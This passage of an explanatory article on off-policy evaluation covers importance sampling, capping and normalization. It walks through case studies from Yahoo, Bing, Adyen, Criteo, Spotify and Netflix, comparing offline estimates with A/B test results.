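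More data will eventually supply examples of an action that the logging policy had a very small chance of taking, but not of one it could never take. An analyst can use the propensities to tell these cases apart, if the system recorded them. In a sequence of decisions, one missing action can also leave the data with no record of what would have followed it.

Another error arises when a team estimates the values of many policies and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest tends to be too high, because policies with positive errors are more likely to be picked. Suppose ten policies all have a true click rate of 0.053, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will average 0.084. With 100 policies it will average 0.103, almost twice the true rate. Estimates from the same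 log usually share some of their errors, which reduces this effect but rarely eliminates it.

Selection also favors policies that are far from the logging policy, because their estimates are noisier. If two equally good policies have estimates with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.03, each is selected half the time. The selected policy's estimate is too high by less than 0.001 on average when it is the more precise of the two, and by about 0.024 when it is the noisier one. A search over thousands of policies will therefore tend to select those whose values are hardest to estimate from the log.

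As with building a policy, the remedy is to estimate the chosen policy's value again on a second set of records. The new estimate has no selection bias, though it may be less precise because it uses fewer records. If noise led the team to pick a mediocre policy, the second estimate will show that the policy is mediocre but won't identify a better one. If the team then uses the second set to choose another policy, it needs a third set to estimate that policy's value without selection bias.

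Finally, the environment may change after the log ends. If only the mix of visitors changes, and the site knows the new mix, it can reweight the records to match. If people start to respond differently to the same action, the old rewards are out of date. Deployment itself sometimes causes the change, because other parties respond strategically to the new policy. Voloshin and colleagues found no good benchmark for this case.

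When click rates change over time, adding older data reduces the error from chance but increases the error from outdated click rates. Suppose the site that logs 1,000 visits a week wants to evaluate a policy that shows B 80% of the time. B's click rate has been falling by 0.2 percentage points a week and will be 8% when the policy launches next week. With one week of data, the typical error is about 0.023, almost all of it from chance. With seven weeks, it falls to about 0.011, because the log is much larger and only slightly out of date. With 26 weeks, it rises to about 0.022, almost all of it from outdated click rates. The usual 95% confidence interval measures only chance variation, so it would not reveal this error. It would be narrowest for the 26-week log, extending about 0.010 on either side of an estimate that is typically too high by 0.022.

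## News, search and payments: logs that include random choices

Importance sampling is most likely to work on logs of random choices made with known probabilities. Yahoo ran early tests on such logs in 2009–10 and Bing did so in 2013. The payments company Adyen published a year-long comparison in January 2025.

### Yahoo's front page

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page featured one story from a pool of about 20, which editors refreshed every hour. For one group of visitors, the site picked the story uniformly at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used this group's log to test a method called *replay*. The analyst goes through the log in order and treats each event as follows:

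1. Work out which story the target policy would pick for this visitor, given the events kept so far.
2. If the visitor saw that story, keep the event, count any click, and update the policy if it is one that learns.
3. If the visitor saw a different story, discard the event and leave the policy as it was.

The estimate is the number of clicks divided by the number of events kept.

Every story had the same 1-in-20 chance of being shown to any visitor, so the kept events are a random twentieth of all visits. For a fixed policy, replay is equivalent to self-normalized importance sampling with a weight of 20 for each kept event and zero for every other event. Replay can also evaluate a policy that learns during the evaluation, because the policy receives feedback only on stories it would have shown.

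The method discards most of the log. With 20 stories to choose from, Yahoo's 40 million random events would leave about 2 million for evaluating any one policy. If the click rate were 5%, the standard error would still be only 0.15 clicks per 1,000 visits. With 2,000 stories, it would be 1.5 clicks per 1,000 visits.

To check the method, Li, Chu and colleagues used a second group of visitors, who saw the story with the highest estimated click rate at the time. The researchers recorded that story every five minutes for ten days in November 2009, then replayed the sequence of choices against the random group's log. They describe the replayed and live click rates as "very close" for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views and for the whole panel each day. They published charts on a disguised scale and no average gap, so outsiders can't express the agreement as a percentage. The gap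 shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of kept events, as expected if it came mainly from chance.

Visitors in the live group often saw the same story several times in a row, which probably made them less likely to click, while visitors in the random group usually saw something new. Without a correction, replay on the random log would probably have overestimated the live policy's clicks per view, so the researchers counted consecutive views of one story by one visitor as a single visit.

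Unlogged business rules also caused problems, for example by forcing a story onto the live page for a set period. Li, Chu and colleagues handled this by dividing each policy's replayed click rate by its live click rate for the day. If the rules affected all policies equally, this ratio would be the same for every policy on a given day. They compared a policy that showed everyone the most popular story with one that did the same within 18 age and gender groups. Over 16 days, the two ratios followed a line with a slope of 1.019. When they compared the most-popular policy with a fully personalized one over 18 days, the slope was 1.113.

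They conclude that replay compares policies reliably, but the second slope leaves some doubt. If that line passes through the origin, replay favored one of the two policies by about 11% relative to the other. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), which evaluated similar policies on the same panel, reported a benefit from personalization of only around 10%.

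### Bing's spelling corrections

Bing's spelling component generates several possible corrections of a query and chooses which to send to the search engine, and this choice affects the results page. Human judges often can't tell which correction is right. For example, someone who types "CCN" may want CNN or may mean CCN. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) therefore used users' clicks to evaluate the choices in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics in Search Engines*.

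For one week in late 2013, Bing randomized the corrections for a small share of users and recorded about 15 million results pages. It always sent the top-scoring candidate and sent each of the others with a probability between 10% and 90%, which was higher for candidates with better scores. The action is the whole set of corrections sent. Suppose a query has two optional candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. If the draws are independent, Bing sends the first without the second with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the target policy would send exactly this set, the matching records get a weight of 1/0.56, or about 1.8, and all other records get a weight of zero.

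At Yahoo, every story was equally likely to appear, so analysts could average the matching records. This doesn't work at Bing, where results weren't equally likely to appear. Suppose half of all queries are easy, with a click rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a click rate of 40%. The true average is 60%. If the log matches the target policy on 90% of the easy queries but only 10% of the hard ones, the plain average of the matching records is 76%. Li, Chen and colleagues found that this unweighted average had a much larger error than the weighted estimate.

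Choosing at random adds variance in proportion to the average of $r^2(1/p - 1)$, where $p$ is the propensity of the target policy's action. With a reward of 1, this is about 0.8 for the set in the example, compared with 3 if all four possible sets were equally likely. Bing's scheme therefore gives more precise estimates than uniform randomization would for policies that mostly agree with the existing scores. But for a policy that sends only the lower-scoring optional candidate, $p$ is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the added variance is about 16.

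Before using the log, the team checked whether each action appeared as often as the recorded propensities implied. Similar checks had exposed errors in earlier versions of the data collection.

Bing also ran a candidate policy live on a fraction of users during the same week. Its estimated and live click rates did not differ significantly, with daily 95% confidence intervals about 0.01 wide. Microsoft multiplied the published rates by a hidden constant, so this width is not in units of actual click rate. Estimates of where on the page users clicked, and how soon, were also close to the live figures. But the comparison involved only one policy, so it provides little evidence of how well the method ranks several.

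Li, Chen and colleagues then used the estimates to tune a new model. They trained it on two thirds of a separate log, chose its most important setting by estimated value on the remaining third, and ran the chosen version in a two-week A/B test, where it beat the production system by a statistically significant margin. Their longer report, *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014), describes a search about cold remedies in which the new model corrected "umecka and zinc" to "umcka and zinc", while the old one looked for the misspelled word. Neither report gives the predicted or actual size of the improvement, so the A/B test confirms only its direction.

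At both Yahoo and Bing, the random and live traffic came from the same days. The comparisons show that reweighting worked, but they don't test whether a log from one month predicts results in the next.

### Adyen's payments

Adyen can adjust how it submits each payment to make the bank more likely to authorize it. The options include requiring the customer to authenticate, reformatting the message to the bank, and retrying immediately (van Rooijen, 2020, *Optimizing payment conversion rates with contextual multi-armed bandits*). The reward is 1 if the bank authorizes the payment, which happens about 90% of the time.

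Adyen's system usually takes the action that its model predicts is most likely to make a payment succeed. The model outputs the probability of success, not the probability that the system will choose each action, so the logs contained no propensities. But for a small share of payments, known as *exploration traffic*, the system picks an action at random. Egg worked out the propensities for this traffic from the way the system randomizes. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2024) reports that a payment typically has between 2 and 15 eligible actions, with a median of four. If there are four and the choice is uniform, each has a propensity of 1/4.

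Egg then compared estimates from the logs with the results of A/B tests completed over a year. Estimates from importance sampling and its self-normalized form had a correlation above 0.8 with the online results every week. The direct method's estimates were consistently negatively correlated with those results, and the doubly robust estimator's correlation was around zero. The variance of importance sampling mostly stabilized after about one million transactions.

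The weights stay small because there are so few actions to choose from, even though a policy that always takes its preferred action is very different from one that chooses at random. Egg calls the ranking paradoxical because of that difference. With four eligible actions, a payment has a weight of 4 if its logged action matches the target policy's choice and zero otherwise, so a million exploration payments are equivalent to about 250,000 from the target policy itself. With 15 eligible actions, the largest weight is 15.

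With a 90% authorization rate, four actions and a million exploration payments, plain importance sampling has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. Self-normalization reduces this to about 0.06 by removing the noise from the number of matching payments. Even the smaller error matters, because the best new policy that Vangara and Egg tested raised authorizations by only 0.1%. Comparisons between policies that agree on most payments are more precise because much of the error cancels.

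Egg suggests that the direct method failed because its reward model did not capture how actions affect authorization. A model can predict success fairly well from the bank, card and amount but still get the small effect of each action wrong, and only that effect distinguishes one policy from another. Suppose the model predicts that an adjustment raises the success rate by 0.5 percentage points, but the adjustment actually lowers it by 0.2. Policies that use the adjustment more often would then have higher estimates but lower actual success rates, so the two would be negatively correlated.

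The doubly robust result is harder to explain. Egg attributes it to the same reward model, but something else probably went wrong, because a bad model does not bias this estimator if the propensities are right. In the four-action example, even a model that predicted 90% for every action would give a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, the same as self-normalization.

Capping, or an error in the propensities, may have made the weights too small. If every weight were half its correct size, importance sampling would return half the true value for every policy, which would not affect the correlation. Self-normalization would cancel the error. But the doubly robust estimate would be halfway between the direct method's estimate and the true value, and averaging a negatively correlated estimate with a correct one can give a correlation near zero. Checking whether the weights average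 1 would reveal this problem, but Egg does not report their average.

### What a weekly correlation says about individual decisions

As a rough guide, if estimated and actual uplifts are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the estimates put about one pair of policies in five in the wrong order. An overestimate shared by all the policies doesn't lower the correlation, but it can make worse policies look like improvements. Egg also lists root mean squared error, which could reveal such a bias, but publishes no values for it.

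Egg also does not say how many tests were used to calculate each week's correlation, or whether the correlation is between uplifts or authorization rates. Authorization rates vary for reasons unrelated to the policy. If one test covered mostly groceries and another mostly airline tickets, estimates and outcomes could be correlated because both were higher for groceries, even if the estimates could not be used to pick the better policy in either test.

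This is more likely because Adyen's A/B tests were noisy, and most were flat or inconclusive. If chance accounted for half the variance in the measured uplifts, even perfect estimates would typically correlate with them at only about 0.71. Weekly correlations above 0.8 therefore suggest that Egg was comparing quantities that vary more than uplifts do, or that the estimates and test results shared some random errors. It is encouraging that the correlations were stable over many weeks, although a test that ran for several weeks may have contributed to several of them.

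A figure from YouTube is easier to interpret because the outcome is explicitly the change in an A/B test and the number of tests is known. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system that shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests. To evaluate a new ranking formula, they score both videos in each pair and keep the higher-scoring one. They then average an outcome, such as whether the viewer liked the video, over the videos they kept. Across 100 past A/B tests, the correlation between this estimate and the online change in one metric was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.88. A correlation for one metric doesn't show how often the estimates would have led to the right decision.

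### What the randomization cost

The three companies paid for their random data in different ways:

| System | Random choice | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | One of about 20 stories, all equally likely | About 40% fewer clicks on those visits | Daily click rates "very close" to live ones |
| Bing | Optional corrections, with probabilities from 10% to 90% | No live figure | No significant difference in daily click rates |
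| Adyen | One of typically 2–15 actions | A less random scheme authorized 0.1% more payments | Weekly correlations above 0.8 |

Yahoo lost many clicks by showing random stories. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, policies that learned from the full log had estimated click rates 1.59 to 1.80 times that of random selection. Random selection therefore earned an estimated 37% to 44% fewer clicks than these policies would have, and the random group made about 36 million visits in one week of May 2009. Yahoo used this traffic to train its live recommendation models as well as to evaluate policies.

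Bing limited the harm from randomization by always sending its top candidate and choosing probabilities that did not severely affect a quality measure based on human judgments. As a result, its logs did not cover any policy that would drop the top candidate.

Random actions lowered Adyen's overall success rate only slightly because few payments received them. Vangara and Egg tested SquareCB, which reduces this loss by choosing actions with lower predicted success rates less often. Over four weeks, the best version raised authorizations by 0.1%, which they estimate at 9 million a year. Among payments where the system did not take its preferred action, the success rate rose by 11%.

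The saving meant less data on unpromising actions. The least exploratory version would choose an action about once in 5,000 payments if its predicted success rate were 10 percentage points below the best. Uniform exploration on 1% of payments, with four eligible actions, would choose it once in 400. Estimating how a policy performs when it uses that action would therefore take about 12 times as many payments as with uniform exploration. Models trained on SquareCB's data also performed 0.2% worse, a larger loss than the original gain. Vangara and Egg attribute this to the data containing fewer failed payments.

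In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) work out how to randomize when the main aim is an accurate importance-sampling estimate. When nothing is known about the target policy or the rewards, choosing actions uniformly at random protects best against the worst case. When both are known, the best probability for each action is proportional to the target policy's probability of choosing it times the square root of its expected reward.

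Suppose a target policy splits visits equally between two items with click rates of 9% and 1%. The square roots of the click rates are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so the best log for estimating the policy's performance shows the first item 75% of the time. This log gets 0.07 clicks per visit, compared with 0.05 for the target policy, and its estimate has about 21% less variance than running the target policy for the same number of visits. The exact click rates wouldn't be known in advance, but even rough predictions can help. In a simulation with 10,000 items, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a policy that chose equally among the ten best. A log of 1,000 visits that chose equally among the ten items with the highest noisy predictions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 visits with uniformly random choices. But the smaller log has no data on the other 9,990 items.

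## Advertising at Criteo and playlists at Spotify

Adyen's system chooses among a few actions for each payment. A shopping banner or a streaming service's home page can take far more forms, which can make importance weights too large to use directly. Two studies from the late 2010s tested off-policy evaluation on such problems. The advertising company Criteo compared its estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests, and Spotify tried to predict the ranking of 12 policies that it also ran online. At both companies, capping the weights gave misleading estimates, and normalizing the capped weights made the estimates more useful.

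### Ranked lists as actions

Criteo's banners show several products at once, in positions that attract different amounts of attention. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the whole ranked list as the action. A banner with six positions and 20 eligible products has about 28 million possible lists (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15).

A common way to randomize a list is to fill one position at a time, giving higher-scoring products a better chance. Each choice has a probability and an importance weight, and multiplying these across positions gives the probability and weight of the whole list. If the target policy is ten times as likely as the logging policy to make the recorded choice at each of six positions, the list has a weight of a million. The weights multiply as they would over a sequence of decisions, even though the user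 sees only one banner.

For one of the A/B tests, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap that would let them detect an uplift of 1%. The variance was acceptable only with a cap below 100, but a guarantee of small bias required a cap above 10²³. The guarantee requires such a high cap because it allows for the worst case, in which users would have clicked on every banner whose weight exceeds the cap. In display advertising only about one banner in 1,000 gets a click, so a 1% uplift is one extra click per 100,000 banners. To guarantee a bias smaller than that, fewer than one in 100,000 of the target policy's lists can have weights above the cap.

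The true bias with a cap of 100 could be much smaller than the worst case, but its size cannot be determined from the capped estimate. Without a cap, the confidence intervals were too wide to support any decision. The doubly robust estimator did not look promising either. A model that predicts click rates near 0.001 explains very little of the variation in individual clicks, which are all 0 or 1, so subtracting its predictions hardly reduces the variance. Gilotte and colleagues therefore set the cap at 100 and tried to estimate what it had removed.

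### The bias from capping and normalizing

Let $\bar w$ be the capped weight and $s = \bar w/w$ the share of the original weight that survives the cap. With $\mu$ for the logging policy and $\pi$ for the target policy, the capped estimate converges to

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar w r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s\,r] = V - \mathbb{E}_\pi[(1-s)\,r].$$

Clicks can't be negative, so on average capping can only lower the estimate. The reduction is small if rewards are low for the actions that the target policy takes much more often than the logging policy did. But a good new policy should earn high rewards from those actions, so capping underestimates the value of the policies a company most wants to find.

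In the 1,000-visit example, item B has a weight of 8, so a cap of 5 removes 37.5% of it. The target policy shows B 80% of the time and B's click rate is 8%, so the cap lowers the estimate by 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.08 = 0.024, from 0.074 to 0.050.

Normalizing divides the capped estimate by the average capped weight, which gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[s\,r]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[s]} = V + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\pi(s, r)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[s]}.$$

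This amounts to assuming that the part removed by the cap would have earned the same average reward as the part that survived. In the example, it raises the estimate from 0.050 to 0.050/0.7, or about 0.071, which is close to the correct 0.074. The remaining error depends on the covariance between the surviving share and the reward. It can be large when both depend on the type of customer, as in an example from Gilotte and colleagues:

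| | Registered customers | Unknown customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Average reward, current policy | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Average reward, new policy | 12 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Share of weight that survives the cap | 0.7 | 1 | 0.97 |

The new policy shows registered customers more bargains and treats everyone else much as before. Its weights are therefore large only for registered customers, who also spend the most. The capped estimate is 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.74. Dividing by 0.97 raises it to about 1.79, which is still about 6% below the current policy's 1.9, even though the new policy would increase the average reward by more than 10%.

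The *piecewise* correction normalizes each group separately. For registered customers, dividing the capped average of 8.4 by 0.7 gives 12, the correct value. Combining the two groups in their true proportions gives 2.1. Real customers don't fall into two obvious groups, so Gilotte and colleagues trained a model on separate data to predict the reward in each context. They grouped contexts with similar predictions, using a logarithmic scale.

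The *pointwise* correction normalizes each context separately, dividing the capped weight by the average share of weight that survives the cap in that context. Most contexts appear only once in the log, so the analyst can't estimate this average from the logged weights. But the analyst knows both policies, and can estimate it by drawing many lists from the target policy for that context and calculating the share of each list's weight that survives the cap. Gilotte and colleagues use a special sampling scheme to avoid the bias from dividing by a noisy average. The estimator needs no reward model, and it only has to process banners that received clicks, because the others contribute zero.

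If very little weight survives the cap in some context, dividing by the surviving share can produce a weight far above the cap and increase the variance again. Lowering the cap for such contexts prevents this. The correction also doesn't remove the bias from covariance within a context. In the 1,000-visit example all visitors are alike, so pointwise normalization gives the same 0.071 as ordinary normalization. Gilotte and colleagues expect this remaining bias to be smaller than the bias the correction removes, because they think a click depends more on what the user already wanted to buy than on which products the banner shows.

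### Criteo's 39 A/B tests

For each A/B test, Gilotte and colleagues estimated the uplift from only the log of the group that saw the production policy, then compared the estimate with the uplift measured online. The 39 tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations. As at Yahoo and Bing, the log and the outcome came from the same period.

| Estimator, with a cap of 100 | Correlation with online uplift | Precision | False negative rate |
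|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Capped and normalized | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Piecewise | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Pointwise | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Precision is the share of policies with positive estimates that also did better online. The ranges after the correlations come from 80% bootstrap intervals, and neighbouring rows are too close to rank with confidence.

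The drop in the false negative rate is the clearest result. Plain capping would have rejected almost two thirds of the real improvements, while the pointwise version would have rejected about one in six. False negatives mattered at Criteo because an A/B test could still catch a false positive.

Gilotte and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the constant underestimation of new policies, combined with more positive than negative test results. But an equal underestimate in every test would leave the correlation unchanged. More likely, the cap removed more weight from policies that differed more from production, and some of those policies were also the best. The correlation could also be due to chance, since its interval includes zero.

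Even the best estimator predicted uplifts only roughly. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with the measured uplifts (95% interval about 0.21 to 0.70, by Fisher's formula), so they account for about a quarter of the variance. Some of the mismatch must come from noise in the A/B tests. Of the policies that the pointwise version rated as improvements, 44% were neutral or worse online.

### Spotify's 12 playlist policies

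Spotify's home page arranges playlists as "cards" on horizontal "shelves". In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of ranked lists by assuming that a policy could choose each card independently of the others. Each action is therefore a single card, chosen from about 200 playlists plus some the user has recently played. The reward is 1 if a user who sees the card streams at least one track from it for 30 seconds.

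A card that the logging policy shows once in 1,000 times and the target policy shows half the time still has a weight of 500. But that weight is a single ratio, while the weight of a Criteo banner multiplies one ratio for every position.

In the summer of 2018, Spotify ran 12 policies online, each on about 1% of users. They differed in their input features, training data and model settings. The best, policy 12, had a streaming rate 1.56 times that of the baseline, policy 1. Each online test included more than 40 million records, enough to find a statistically significant difference between the policies in 65 of the 66 pairs. Gruson and colleagues then tried to reproduce the policies' online ranking from 1.34 million records logged by production systems, and from a much smaller log of users who saw the cards in random order.

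| Estimator | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order, out of 66 | Online streaming rate of the top-ranked policy (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 47 | 1.38 |
| Cap of 100 | 0.33 | 44 | 1.38 |
| Cap of 100,000, normalized | 0.64 | 54 | 1.49 |
| Shuffled log, no cap | 0.39 | 46 | 1.42 |

Only the normalized estimator had a statistically significant correlation with online performance. The 12 policies averaged 1.38 online, so a team that chose the policy with the highest unnormalized estimate would have done no better than by choosing at random. The normalized estimator ranked the two best policies in the top two, but in the wrong order.

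All four methods correctly placed the baseline last, which accounts for 11 of the correct pairs in each row. Among the other 11 policies, the Kendall correlations are only 0.31, 0.20, 0.56 and 0.27. Identifying an outdated baseline is useful but easier than choosing among plausible replacements.

The normalized estimates were much less accurate about the size of the improvements. They were too high for all 11 new policies. For policy 12, the estimate was 2.59 times the baseline, while the true figure was 1.56. An underestimate of the baseline would raise all the ratios, but it can't explain why the estimates also exaggerated the relative differences among the new policies.

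The shuffled log had no bias from the logging policy, but it contained only 6,285 sessions. A target policy that always picked the same one of 200 cards would match the random choice in only about 31 sessions, compared with about 2 million matches in Yahoo's random log.

### Why the worst ranking looked the most certain

Lowering the cap from 1,000,000 to 100 reduced the typical standard error by a factor of about 12, so 57 of the 66 pairs appeared significantly different. But 19 of those pairs were in the wrong order, including 18 that the online tests had clearly separated. With the normalized estimator and the high cap, only 28 pairs appeared significantly different, and 26 of them were in the right order.

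The cap reduces chance variation but adds bias, and a significance test measures only the chance variation. With more data, the estimates would have looked even more certain while converging on the wrong values.

Without normalization, this bias can also change the ranking of the policies. The capped estimate equals the normalized estimate multiplied by the average capped weight, which depends on how much the policy differs from the logging policy. If two policies are equally good, the one closer to the logging policy will tend to have the higher estimate because capping removes less of its weight.

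Gruson and colleagues also simulated 100,000 repetitions of the evaluation to see how often each policy would come first. They drew each set of 12 estimates from a normal distribution with means, variances and covariances estimated from the log. Without normalization, policy 12 had at most a 1% chance of coming first at any cap. With normalization, policy 11 was the most likely to come first at every cap of 1 or more, and policy 12 also had a real chance once the cap exceeded about 10,000. A team that can run several A/B tests could use such probabilities to choose which policies to include.

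The best cap at Spotify was 1,000 times the one Criteo used. Gruson and colleagues identified the Spotify cap by comparing the estimates with the online results, so a team without those results would have had to guess. The best cap might be different for another set of policies.

### Estimating a difference instead of two levels

All 12 Spotify estimates came from the same log, so they shared much of their error. If a rarely shown card happened to get a few extra streams, the estimates rose for every policy that favored it. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels the shared part:

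$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1 - \hat V_2) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat V_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat V_1, \hat V_2).$$

This is why two policies can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap, as happened with policies 2 and 6 under the normalized estimator.

Suppose we use the site's 1,000 logged visits to compare a policy that shows B 80% of the time with one that shows it 70% of the time. The estimates are 0.074 and 0.071, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.020. If they came from separate logs, their difference of 0.003 would have a standard error of 0.030. But they come from the same log, and each click on B counts as 8 clicks in the first estimate and 7 in the second. An unexpected click on B therefore changes the difference by one eighth as much as it changes the first estimate, and the standard error of the difference is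 only 0.003.

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference directly with the weight

$$\frac{\pi_1(a \mid x) - \pi_2(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

If both policies would choose the recorded action with the same probability, the weight is zero and the record has no effect. The benefit disappears when the policies never choose the same action, because no click contributes to both estimates and there is no shared error to cancel. Bias cancels only if it affects both estimates equally, and the bias from Spotify's cap of 100 did not.

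Jeunen and Ustimenko also trained a policy for a short-video platform to maximize a cautious estimate of its improvement over production. In a 14-day A/B test with 14.8 million users, the policy raised the reward it was trained to maximize by 0.14% to 0.32%. A policy trained on the ordinary estimate gained 0.04% to 0.27% in a separate test. The ranges overlap, and neither test shows how accurately the method predicted the gain.

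Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that paired estimates can identify the better policy more reliably than an A/B test. They simulated pairs of video recommenders using viewing data for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. For one pair of fairly similar policies, importance sampling on one policy's log chose the worse policy in 9.05% of 10,000 trials, while comparing the two groups' averages in a simulated A/B test chose it in 27.49%. The importance-sampling estimates were individually noisier, but their errors largely cancelled when the policies were compared. The simulation had exact propensities and unchanging users, and when the policies were less similar, large weights removed the advantage.

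The same idea can make real A/B tests more efficient. Konishi and colleagues weight each record in both groups by $(\pi_A - \pi_B)/(\pi_A + \pi_B)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. In their simulations, this matched the usual error rate with half the data. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that a similar method that also subtracts a suitable constant from the rewards never has a higher variance than comparing group averages. Both methods assume that the new policy affects users only through the recorded action. If the new policy also slows page loading, for example, an ordinary A/B test measures that effect, but these methods ignore it in cases where the two policies always agree.

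### Why Spotify's results were better

Criteo's best correlation was 0.49 and Spotify's was 0.64, but they are not directly comparable because Criteo's is between uplifts and Spotify's is between ranks. If estimates and outcomes were jointly normal, Criteo's 0.49 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.33. That would mean its estimates put about two thirds of pairs in the right order, compared with 82% at Spotify.

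| | Criteo | Spotify |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A ranked list of products | One card out of about 200 |
| Comparison | 39 A/B tests of new policies against production | 12 policies, all evaluated on the same log |
| Differences of interest | Around 1% | Up to 56% |
| Best correlation | 0.49 | 0.64 (Kendall) |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.21 to 0.70 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

Spotify had the easier problem in almost every respect. It had far fewer possible actions, its policies differed much more, and its online measurements were precise enough that nearly all the disagreement between estimates and online results came from errors in the estimates. Criteo was looking for small uplifts, so both its estimates and its online results were noisy. However, Spotify's result rests on only 12 policies, a third as many as Criteo's, and the interval around its correlation is so wide that the true value could be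 no better than Criteo's.

### Large catalogs and several stages

More recent data from Criteo suggest that the basic problem remains. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (Betlei, 2026) reports that for individual products, the effective sample size on production logs is about 0.3% of the number of records. The recommender almost always shows the products it scores highest, so the logs contain little data on the others.

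One remedy is to group similar products and use the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing the group as the weight. Suppose the logging policy shows red shoes 9.9% of the time and blue shoes 0.1% of the time, while the target policy shows each 5% of the time. The individual weights are about 0.5 and 50, but the group's weight is 1. The estimate is unbiased if both colors have the same click rate. But if red shoes get clicks 4% of the time and blue shoes 8%, the group adds 0.0040 to the estimate when it should add 0.0060, because the log consists almost entirely of red shoes.

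Betlei tested grouping in simulations based on a video app's records of randomly shown items, with 7,339 items and 5,000 records per log. The true value was 0.499. Grouping reduced the typical error of self-normalized importance sampling from 0.155 to 0.087 when the group size was chosen using the true value. A version that set the group size from the log alone had an error of 0.109.

The ranking of policies improved much less. Across 16 simulated policies, the Kendall correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.13 with 1,000 records and from 0.15 to 0.18 with 5,000. A correlation of 0.18 means that only 59% of policy pairs are in the right order. Grouping also can't distinguish policies that differ only in which items they choose within each group.

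Large services often first narrow the catalog to a short list of candidates and then rank those. If a new first stage finds products that the old one never did, the log has no data on them, and importance sampling counts their rewards as zero. In *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try two fixes. One assumes that new products bring about the same reward as products common to both systems, and the other estimates their rewards from the most similar old products.

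Wang, Shi and colleagues tested both repairs on public data from a fashion retailer by hiding 40 of 80 products from the log, chosen at random or by their position in a list. Combined with a reward model, the first repair reduced the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimator by 68% and the second by 71%. They did not test the estimates against a live system, where new products might differ more from old ones than the hidden products differed from the rest.

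*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) steers the choice toward systems that the log covers well by subtracting a penalty proportional to the mean squared weight, calculated from both stages together. In simulations and a test with film ratings, this method selected policies with better coverage, though not always those with the highest value.

Page layout raises a different problem, which better coverage of individual cards won't solve. Gruson and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for one card may depend on the card before it. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (Kang, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which 87 people chose films from pages of horizontal rows. The rows were in random order, but the chance that people clicked a film they had looked at still varied significantly between rows. A policy that moves a playlist to another shelf may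 therefore change how often people stream it after seeing it. Kang found no off-policy estimators designed for such pages and plans to develop some.

In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) instead use language models to choose between two lists. The resulting rankings of recommenders were stable under different definitions of a good list, while off-policy estimators were reliable only when the definition matched the logged behavior. Real users might still disagree with the models' choices, and Bonin and colleagues propose the method only as an extra filter before live tests.

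Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that subtracting the best constant from every reward before weighting, then adding it back afterward, gives a lower mean squared error than normalization in large samples. In the 1,000-visit example, however, this reduces the variance by less than 0.1%.

Netflix provides a new comparison with online results. The company already uses importance sampling as its main offline measure for choosing artwork and video previews, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to the rows of titles on the Netflix home page. They estimated how much viewing Netflix would lose if it removed a row and another took its place. Netflix selects rows partly at random,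 with known probabilities, so they could use weighted averages to estimate a row's benefit when it was eligible to appear. They then multiplied this benefit by the probability that the row was eligible.

Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variance in the measured losses, a correlation of about 0.91 (95% interval about 0.67 to 0.98). The tests covered two families of rows, so a difference between the families might explain some of the agreement. Removing a row is also a smaller change than replacing the ranking policy, and the log already contains many pages without that row. Criteo's policies, by contrast, could choose lists that its production system almost never showed.

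## Ad auctions, films and short videos: logs without random choices

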